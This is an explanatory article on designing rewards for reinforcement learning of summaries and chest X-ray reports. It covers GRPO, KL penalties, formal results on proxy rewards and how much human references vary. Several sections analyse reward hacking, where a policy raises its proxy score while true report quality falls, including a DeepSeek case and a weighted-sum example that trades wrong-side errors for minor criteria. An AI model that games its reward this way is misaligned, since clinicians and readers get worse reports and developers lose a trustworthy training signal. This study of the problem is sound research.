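# Reward design for report generation and summarisation: why these tasks resist verifiable rewards

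## What a verifiable reward is and what a written report lacks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. A reward function gives each output a number, and an update makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Since late 2024, the method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. It is much harder to apply to summarisation and to report generation, such as writing up what an X-ray shows. Two radiologists may describe the same image in different words and both be right. A summary may contain no false sentence and still leave out the only fact its reader needed. Reward design for these tasks means devising a score that stands in for the quality of the writing, then finding out how a model behaves when it is trained to increase that score.

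### How a reward trains a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for producing text from an input. Because the draws are random, a policy given the same article five times will usually write five different summaries. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation, because if all the summaries were identical, there would be no better one to reinforce.

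Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the reinforcement learning loop with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It starts by switching at random and, over many rounds, learns a sensible rule. For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the temperature reading, and the whole output usually counts as a single action, so an eighty-word radiology report receives one reward rather than one for each word.

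Training of this kind normally starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to reproduce example outputs word by word. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports and noted that the word-by-word objective ignores a report's clinical usefulness. Writing "right" for "left" and writing "minor" for "small" each get one word wrong, but a reward computed on the finished text could penalise the first much more heavily.

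The algorithm that turns rewards into updates in many of these experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The older standard method trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy writes several outputs for the same input, and their average reward serves as the yardstick. Each output then has an advantage:

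advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that a policy writes four summaries of one article and that they earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Their mean square is 0.08, which gives a standard deviation of 0.283. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first summary more probable and the last less probable, and the middle two contribute nothing to it. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training objective, points out that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the summed squares by three instead of four would change the nonzero advantages to +1.22 and −1.22. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

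If the same four summaries instead score 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, the advantages at the ends are still +1.41 and −1.41, because the division rescales any spread. This cannot happen with a check that returns only 0 or 1, since two outputs differ by a full point or not at all. With an estimated quality score, a gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the scorer, yet the update treats it like a gap of 0.4. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division but gives less weight to hard questions where only a few attempts succeed.

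When all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that input. Many developers of reasoning models therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Basic GRPO also gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a report with one wrong word gets a low reward, training makes all its words less likely, including the correct ones, and only comparison over many samples can isolate the error.

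Many recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The simplest estimate takes an output written by the policy and computes the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. An output twenty times as probable under the policy as under the reference model adds ln 20, about 3, and an output equally probable under both adds nothing. The penalty is multiplied by a coefficient, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in the chest X-ray training of Gundersen and colleagues.

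The penalty discourages the policy from producing text that scores well but that nobody would write. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. But the penalty does not measure quality, so it slows moves towards better and worse reports equally. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped it as their runs grew longer and their reward functions became less prone to over-optimisation. A developer's choice of penalty strength therefore depends partly on how trustworthy the reward is.

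### Rewards that a program can check

Previously, the reward usually came from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model, replaced the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise, and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Lambert, who worked on that model, compares two prompts. One asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and a line of code can extract the final answer and compare it with 77. The other asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. Scoring that response means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no definitive answer to compare it with.

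A verifiable task can have many correct outputs. Lambert recalls that the team behind the method first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but that name suits mathematics better than programming. Many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers, and unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known results, can accept any of them. The task needs a procedure that settles whether an output is correct, whatever form the output takes.

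DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), did much to popularise the approach. The first of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned from rule-based rewards, which are calculated from stated rules without any model of human preferences. For a mathematics problem, the policy had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and the accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the accuracy reward was based on a compiler and a set of test cases. A format reward, given equal weight to the accuracy reward, was for enclosing the reasoning between designated markers. The policy generated 16 outputs per question during training, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, and the latest policy replaced the reference model every 400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics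 competition for school students, the average share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

The format reward depends only on whether the markers are in place, not on the quality of the reasoning between them. Rules can check similar features of a radiology report, such as its headings or length, but clinicians seldom worry about those.

DeepSeek's training set also left out mathematical proofs, because their correctness is difficult to determine. It kept competition problems that ended in a number or an expression, so the criterion was whether an answer could be checked, not how difficult the problem was. Proofs can be checked by a program if they are written in a formal language, and Lambert lists earlier work that trained models on that kind of verification.

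DeepSeek's researchers gave two reasons for not using neural reward models on the reasoning tasks. Retraining such a model takes substantial computation and complicates the procedure. More seriously, they had seen that reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy raises its reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. But the final DeepSeek-R1 model still needed a reward for general requests such as creative writing and editing. The researchers trained a helpfulness reward model for these requests on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another DeepSeek model judged which response in each pair was better. During training against this reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The researchers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

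That single training curve shows that a learned reward can keep rising while something its designers cared about, in this case programming performance, declines. It doesn't show whether the model's writing also got worse. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reliable reward models as hard to construct for some tasks, including writing, and calls scaling reinforcement learning on those tasks an open challenge. As a stopgap for such tasks, DeepSeek had people annotate supervised training data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

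Almost two years after that model, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same obstacles: open-ended tasks have no ground truth to verify against, human annotation is expensive, and learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

### One small effusion, three wordings

Suppose a radiologist looked at a chest X-ray and wrote the first of these texts, and a model wrote the other two.

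- Reference: "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."
- Version A: "A little fluid has collected at the left base. No air in the pleural space."
- Version B: "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

The pleural space is the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall. A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid in that gap, and a pneumothorax is air in it, which can make the lung collapse. The left base is the lowest part of the left lung, where fluid tends to settle when the patient is upright. Version A is correct but worded differently from the radiologist's version. Version B has one wrong word, which would lead a clinician who relied on it to look for the fluid on the wrong side of the chest. The radiologist's version is the reference text, the human-written text that a reward function compares an output with.

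Exact matching rejects both versions, which is unfair to Version A. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write this kind of verifiable reward as a function that returns 1 if the output matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose that, under GRPO, the policy writes A, B and two other reports, and none repeats the reference word for word. All four earn 0, so all four advantages are zero and the update cannot reinforce A over B. Counting shared words would separate the two, but B would score higher because it has five of the reference's six words.

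Reports are hard to verify partly because many different outputs are acceptable. The same is true of programs, as the Fibonacci example showed, but unit tests can judge a program by what it does when it runs. A report can't be run, so a reader, human or machine, has to decide whether Version A and the reference mean the same thing, and readers make mistakes. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) expresses this difference formally. Mathematics and code have a verifier V(x, y) that returns 0 or 1 for an input x and an output y. For summarisation, the true objective is a hidden quality function Q(x, y), and no verifier for it exists. The paper therefore changes the task into a game in which the environment makes one player the spy and records who it is, so that a program can check the other players' guesses exactly. The program verifies only the spy's identity, so whether skill at the game leads to better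 summaries has to be measured separately.

Quality also has several dimensions, while the reward is a single number. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) observes that an open-ended output may satisfy some aspects of a request and fail others, so no single deterministic criterion captures success. A reward can still reflect partial success when there is an objective way to measure it. Gundersen and colleagues also trained their model to draw boxes around findings and anatomical structures on the image, and rewarded it according to how much its boxes overlapped with the reference boxes, so a partly correct box earned partial credit. There is no such measure for ranking a report that puts the effusion on the correct side but overlooks a pneumothorax against one that mentions both but puts the effusion on the wrong side, so somebody has to decide how much each error counts.

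Gunjal and colleagues, who derive rewards from rubrics (lists of weighted criteria), say the criteria should cover qualities including accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety. A slightly different set of five is convenient for reports and summaries.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example of a failure | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Every statement agrees with the image or the source text | The report puts a left effusion on the right | The image or the source |
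| Completeness | The text contains every finding or point that its reader needs | The report mentions the effusion and omits a visible pneumothorax | The image or the source, and a view of what matters |
| Coherence | The statements fit together and follow a sensible order | One sentence rules out an effusion and the next calls it small | Mostly the text alone |
| Conciseness | The text spends no words that its reader could do without | The report denies a pneumothorax three times | The text, and a view of what the reader needs |
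| Clinical appropriateness | Content, emphasis and advice suit the patient and the decision at hand | The report advises a repeat X-ray in six weeks for a large pneumothorax in a breathless patient | Clinical judgement and knowledge of the case |

Improving a report on one dimension can make it worse on another. An extra sentence about a doubtful shadow may make a radiology report more complete but less concise and perhaps less accurate. A report that mentions only what is beyond doubt will score well on accuracy but may omit so much that it is useless.

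Much of the checking needs evidence from outside the text, as the last column of the table shows. Version B is fluent, orderly and short, and its wording gives no sign of the error. Summaries are somewhat easier to check, because the source is also a text and a program can compare the two sentence by sentence, but the source does not show which omissions matter to a given reader. Checking an X-ray report requires a person or program that can read the image, or a reference text that stands in for it. The radiologist who wrote the reference may have missed a finding or left out one that seemed unimportant, and reports often compare the image with earlier ones. Gundersen and colleagues tested their model on single X-rays and used reference reports with mentions of earlier studies removed, because one image cannot show that an effusion has grown since last week.

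Solving one of these problems would not solve the others. A perfect paraphrase detector would accept Version A and reject Version B, but it could not determine how heavily to penalise an omission relative to a wrong side, and it would repeat any mistake in the reference. Training therefore optimises a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the desired quality, and designers usually assemble this score from several partial ones.

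## Formal results on rewards that score only part of quality

Economists encountered the problem of rewards that measure only part of quality when they studied how to design pay, and later work on AI borrows much of their reasoning. The results below rest on different assumptions, which affect how useful each result is to a developer training a model to write reports.

### Paying for the task that can be measured

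In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the outcome depends on how teaching the tested skills affects the attention a teacher can give to the rest.

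A worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which the employer cannot. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured output. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra pay only just covers the extra personal cost. If the measurement has no noise, the best bonus for the employer is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on task 2 raises the cost of further effort on that same task. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If work on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.6, the best bonus is 1.6.

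In the extreme case, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is split between the tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-improvement contractor whose client can measure punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. Their proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus.

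Similarly, a supervised fine-tuned model may write fairly concise reports without any reward for conciseness. Leaving it as it is, with no reinforcement learning, would correspond to paying a fixed wage. But a model does not tire, so the argument applies only if "effort" stands for something else that is scarce, such as the length of the report, the reader's time or the amount of change that a KL penalty allows. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer can seldom do this, because completeness and conciseness are properties of the same sentences.

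*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) carried the economics over to AI and argued that a perfect reward specification is routinely impossible, much as a complete contract is. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the comparison into a model. A policy has a fixed budget of effort to spread over N dimensions of quality, and the reward covers K of them, with K smaller than N. The designer values dimension i at wᵢ and the reward weights it at rᵢ. The policy behaves as if its own weights were:

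- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the reward covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it omits

λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the reward drives behaviour. If effort has diminishing returns, a dimension the reward omits never gets more effort than in the ideal allocation, and normally gets less. For example, if the designer values two dimensions at 1 each, the reward covers only the first with weight 0.9, and λ = 0.5, then the policy's weights are 0.95 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the first dimension gets 78 per cent of the effort instead of the ideal half.

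Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the policy's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. The index is informative only when compared with those of the other dimensions. They read a value below 1 as a sign of too little effort on a dimension that the reward covers, but in the example the first dimension has an index of 0.95 and gets far too much effort. A single score equal to the designer's own weighted total would rank every report correctly, which contradicts their argument that a single overall score cannot help because one number carries only one dimension of feedback. The harm comes from leaving valued qualities out of the score, however many numbers the scorer returns.

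The shortfall in this theorem is relative to an ideal allocation, and the starting model may be far from ideal. A model that starts out writing poor reports can improve even on the dimensions the reward omits, especially if they are correlated with the rewarded ones, as coherence may be with accuracy. Wang and Huang accept that such correlation weakens the distortion, which disappears only if the correlation is perfect.

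### Omitted attributes and a reader's limited time

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the worker with a machine that optimises whatever objective it receives. In this model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls. The designer's objective includes only some of the attributes.

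A state s has L attributes, and attribute i cannot fall below bᵢ. The true utility U(s) increases in all L attributes. Resources limit the machine to states with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases in every attribute. The proxy utility increases in J of the attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the others.

If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

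Suppose a clinician has 100 seconds for each case and divides them between reading the report and looking at the image. A report that takes c seconds to read is worth √c for its completeness, because the most important findings come first and later ones add less. Its conciseness is worth √(100 − c), because it leaves 100 − c seconds for the image. The reward counts only completeness.

| Reading time (seconds) | Completeness (the reward) | Conciseness (omitted) | True value |
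|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.00 | 9.17 | 13.17 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 7.75 | 6.32 | 14.07 |
| 84 | 9.17 | 4.00 | 13.17 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

A policy that starts with terse 16-second reports improves them as it lengthens them to 50 seconds, and they become worse than at the start only beyond 84 seconds. If the policy starts at 50 seconds instead, every second it adds makes its reports worse. The reward rises throughout in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from the reward curve when to stop.

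The loss here is limited because conciseness cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level u, however low. For every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. This typically holds when each attribute yields less and less utility for the resources it uses. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must also be low enough.

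A length limit keeps the true value from falling as far. If no report may take more than 60 seconds, the true value in the example ends at 14.07, close to the best possible. A reward that reaches its maximum once the report has covered a fixed list of points would have the same effect if covering the list took 60 seconds. The theorem assumes a proxy that keeps rising with the rewarded attributes, so it does not cover such a reward.

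Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two main remedies. The first prevents the machine from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the example this is safe but useless, because a report that must leave 84 seconds free cannot grow. The second lets the designer revise the proxy at short intervals, each time rewarding the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resource. At 16 seconds, another second of findings raises the value of completeness by about 0.125 and lowers that of conciseness by about 0.055, so the designer should reward completeness. At 50 seconds the two effects are equal and the designer should stop.

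The guarantee for this second remedy covers small steps. It also assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so frees resources for a rewarded one. Without that assumption, the designer's safest choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, provided that the functions for utility and resource use are also suitably curved.

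Real training differs from this model in two ways. The theorems describe optimisation carried to its limit, whereas a training run may stop after a few hundred steps, so they indicate the direction of drift but not how far a given run will go. They also assume that the machine can free resources by cutting an attribute the reward omits. This assumption fits conciseness well but coherence less well, because an incoherent report is not much shorter than a coherent one, so a policy would gain little by abandoning coherence.

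### When a proxy ranks policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped the assumption of scarce resources and asked when a proxy would be safe whatever path the training took. They compare two reward functions over a set of policies. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The pair is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

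J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. By the main theorem, two reward functions are unhackable on a set that includes all policies, including random ones, only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. No proxy that usefully simplifies the true reward meets this condition.

The result is very strong because it covers random policies. Suppose there are three possible reports on an X-ray, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. The proxy ranks the reports correctly. But a policy that always writes the middle report has a higher true average than one that tosses a coin to choose between the best and the worst (0.6 against 0.5), and a lower proxy average (0.4 against 0.5), so this pair of rewards is hackable.

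The example does not depend on the coin. A policy that writes the best report for half its patients and the worst for the other half has the same averages as the coin-tosser, and a hospital would have good reason to worry about it. But training that fully maximised this proxy would end with the best report for every patient, which also maximises the true reward. The theorem proves that a harmful move between policies exists, but a particular training run may never make it.

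Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem holds for any set with volume in the space of policies, even one that contains only policies close to the best or only policies that are almost deterministic. For finite sets, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Language models fall between these cases. A network with a fixed number of parameters can produce infinitely many policies but not every distribution over texts, so the set of policies it can produce may have no volume. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite set without volume that allows a useful unhackable proxy and another in which the same simplification fails.

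In one corollary, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies: the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for a repaired proxy. It concludes that the proxy and the true reward do not rank these two in opposite orders. This comparison is much closer to what a developer wants to know before replacing one model with another.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should separate reasonable but imperfect proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, whereas the strict definition classes nearly all of both as hackable. The theorem therefore means that a reward made of partial scores cannot be counted on to be safe by construction, and only measurement can show how much quality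 a particular run loses.

### How a weighted sum trades one criterion for another

Designers often combine partial scores into a weighted sum, so very different reports can earn the same total. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that compressing many qualities into few numbers in this way is one cause of reward hacking, but they have not proved it.

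Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each clean room. The proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom at 2 and cleaning only the kitchen at 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, the proxy would rank these two options correctly.

Suppose a reward for radiology reports gives a weight of 0.5 to naming the correct side of the chest and 0.1 to each of five minor criteria about detail and layout. Before training, a policy names the correct side in 98 per cent of reports and meets three minor criteria on average. After training, it names the correct side in 90 per cent and meets four minor criteria on average.

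- Before: 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.79
- After: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85

The reward has risen by 0.06 even though wrong-side reports have increased from 2 to 10 per hundred. With these weights, meeting one more minor criterion per report offsets 20 additional wrong-side reports per hundred. If the weight on the correct side were 5 instead of 0.5, this change would lower the total reward from 5.2 to 4.9. But one more minor criterion per report would still offset two additional wrong-side reports per hundred. A larger weight reduces this number but never brings it to zero.

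The sum allows such a trade but does not require it. A policy that named the correct side every time and met all five minor criteria would earn the maximum under either set of weights. Losses arise when the criteria compete. For example, the minor criteria may call for extra detail, and each extra detail is another chance to name the wrong side. If reading the image better improves performance on every criterion, training on the sum can improve them all.

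### Why a KL penalty may fail to contain the error

A KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this limits the damage from a flawed reward depends on how often the reward is wildly wrong. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A quantity such as X is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, meaning that e^(ax) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every a > 0.

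If the rewards of the reference model's outputs are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the reference model below the limit. One construction raises the probability of exceeding a very high reward t to 1/t, for example from 1/t³ under the reference model.

- At t = 100, the new policy turns a one-in-a-million event into a one-in-a-hundred event. The average reward rises by about 1.5, at a KL cost of 0.08.
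- At t = 10,000, it turns a one-in-a-trillion event into a one-in-ten-thousand event. The average again rises by about 1.5, and the cost is only 0.0017.

With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the penalties for the same two moves are 0.94 and 1.00, so the penalty still limits the policy. If the extreme scores in the heavy-tailed case come from the error X, the policy's reward becomes very high while its true utility is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

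Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without bound. This result depends heavily on independence. In one of their examples without it, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the score has a large random error for outputs within one unit of the average and no error elsewhere. The highest scores then come from outputs near the average that happen to have large positive errors. They state that selecting for ever higher scores returns utility to its average, but the calculation gives a limit one unit above it, because the better outputs within the noisy band need a smaller error to reach the same score. Either way, utility stops rising while the score continues to rise. They suggest that dependence of this general kind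 explains the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2023 with reward models that were probably light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out sequences with higher rewards.

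Many partial scores for reports and summaries run from 0 to 1, and a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average of such a score by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2 the limit reaches 1 and no longer restricts anything, and a policy can easily drift that far over the many tokens of a whole report. The wrong-side example above did not require extreme scores. GRPO also limits the advantage of any one output, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16, the advantage cannot exceed √15, about 3.9, however extreme the raw reward.

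Even so, heavy-tailed rewards can harm training under GRPO. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on rewards from a small reward model. They raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which kept the scores in the same order but stretched the extremes. A stronger reward model provided the held-out score. Under a KL penalty, this score first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, while the training reward generally kept rising.

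Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily, made the held-out score steadier, and it typically rose and then levelled off. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 for the first move and 9.2 for the second, so the penalty grows as the exploited event becomes rarer. The accompanying theorem limits how far the proxy reward can inflate but does not guarantee any gain in true quality. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their rewards heavy-tailed and note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt.

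## How much expert-written reports and summaries differ

A reference text can serve as an answer key only if another competent writer, given the same image or article, would have written something equivalent. Writers may disagree about the facts, as when one radiologist sees a small effusion and another sees none. They may agree on the facts but not on which ones matter, as when only one mentions an old rib fracture. Or they may report the same facts in different styles. A reward that compares outputs with a single reference combines these differences into one number, and a better reference would remove only some of them.

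### Which facts writers choose to include

*Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) describes the pyramid method. Annotators compare several human summaries of the same source and identify content units, which are pieces of information no longer than a clause. They group phrases that express the same unit in different words. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. When sorted by weight, the units form a pyramid, with a few at the top that every writer included and many at the bottom that only one writer included.

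Their example uses ten news articles about a financial crisis at Philippine Airlines in 1998. Four people each summarised the articles in 100 words, and the annotators found 35 units.

| Summaries containing the unit | Number of units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | The airline has a debt of $2.1 billion |
| 3 | 6 | Its pilots went on strike |
| 2 | 12 | It is Asia's oldest airline |
| 1 | 15 | The president rejected a government bailout |

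Fifteen of the 35 units appear in only one summary. The weights add up to 65, so an average summary contains about 16 units, and the counts imply that any two summaries share seven on average. If one summary served as the reference and the reward were the share of its units found in the output, another of the four writers would score only about 0.43 on average. A perfect paraphrase detector would not raise this figure, because the annotators had already matched the units by meaning.

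The pyramid score divides the total weight of a summary's units by the highest total that the same number of units could reach. For ten units, the highest total is 30, reached by including both units of weight 4, all six of weight 3 and two of weight 2. A summary with two units of weight 4, three of weight 3, three of weight 2 and two of weight 1 has a total of 25 and scores 0.83. Any two of the twelve units of weight 2 will do, so 66 different selections of ten units earn a perfect score.

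The evaluation that supplied these summaries used a single reference, so judges compared three of the airline summaries with the fourth and gave them 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. On the pyramid, all four score between 0.76 and 0.95, but these scores are inflated because each summary was used to build the pyramid.

In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) measured how many reference summaries are needed for a stable score. They gathered ten summaries for each of three sets of articles and scored each summary against pyramids built from one to nine of the others. With a single reference, the same summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to almost 0.8. They took the nine-reference scores as the standard and treated differences below 0.06 as negligible. With one reference, equally informative summaries appeared to differ 41 per cent of the time, and the worse of two unequal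 summaries scored higher 8 per cent of the time. With five references, the first error fell to 5 per cent and the second practically disappeared.

In GRPO training with one reference per article, such score gaps between equally good summaries become advantages, so the update favours outputs that happen to share the reference writer's choices. Much of this effect is noise that tends to cancel out across many articles and writers. But if most writers in a dataset share a habit, such as always naming the company's chairman, the effect does not cancel out and the policy learns the habit.

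Even five references may be too few to settle what an ideal summary contains. In *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of one BBC report on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They found 256 distinct facts, of which only three appeared in every summary, and those three amount to "Fortuyn was murdered". When summaries were ranked against two different single references, chosen at random, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.20, and a stable consensus needed at least 30 to 40 summaries. That is a stricter test than keeping clearly unequal summaries in the right order. Forty of the writers were Dutch students working in English, and 87 of the 256 facts did not come from the article, including a false one, that police arrested the suspect at the scene.

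More references can therefore show how many writers consider a fact important, and they make one writer's mistakes easier to spot. But the pyramid still has only one set of weights for the 35 units, so it can't reflect what a particular reader needs. An airline's creditor would weight the units differently from a stranded passenger.

### Faulty references in news datasets

Large news datasets usually have one reference per article, often taken from text that was not written as a summary. The CNN/Daily Mail dataset uses the bullet-point highlights that accompanied articles on the two websites. XSum uses the bold opening of each BBC article and removes it from the article, so the reference can state facts that the remaining text lacks.

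In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers rated summaries of 100 articles from each dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, faithfulness averaged 0.37 for the XSum references and 0.97 for an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 prompted without examples. When the prompt included five XSum references as examples, the model's average fell to 0.77. Training a policy to resemble such references could also make its summaries less faithful.

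The researchers then hired six freelance writers and assigned three of them to each of 100 articles. The new summaries had a faithfulness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the old references across both datasets. Coherence rose from 3.59 to 4.39 out of 5 and relevance from 3.45 to 4.26. The new references also made ROUGE-L more useful. This automatic score measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Its correlation with the faithfulness of systems was −0.27 with the old XSum references, so it tended slightly to favour less faithful systems, but the correlation was much more positive with the freelancers' summaries.

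Readers still disagreed when the references were better. Annotators compared the freelancers' summaries with the model's and liked them equally well overall. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.32 on which summary contained more information and only 0.07 on which they preferred overall. Each annotator's preferences were stable but differed from the others', so no single reference could satisfy them all. One annotator, who had also written summaries for the project, paraphrased heavily in their own but chose the model's 57 per cent of the time, even though the model copied much more from the article.

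Good summaries also differ a great deal in wording. *References Matter* (2025) compared human summaries of the same text with each other and found average ROUGE-L scores between 25 and 29 out of 100 on three datasets. For a typical article in one of these datasets, the human summaries' scores on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, spanned about 35 points, while those of competing systems spanned fewer than 20. With one reference per article, the ranking of systems under ROUGE depended strongly on which reference the researchers drew. Scores designed to capture meaning gave steadier rankings.

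The faults that Zhang and colleagues found also occur in other datasets. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) found that the references in XL-Sum, another news dataset, were less consistent with their articles than any of the model summaries it tested. A set of higher-quality human summaries scored about 0.23 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

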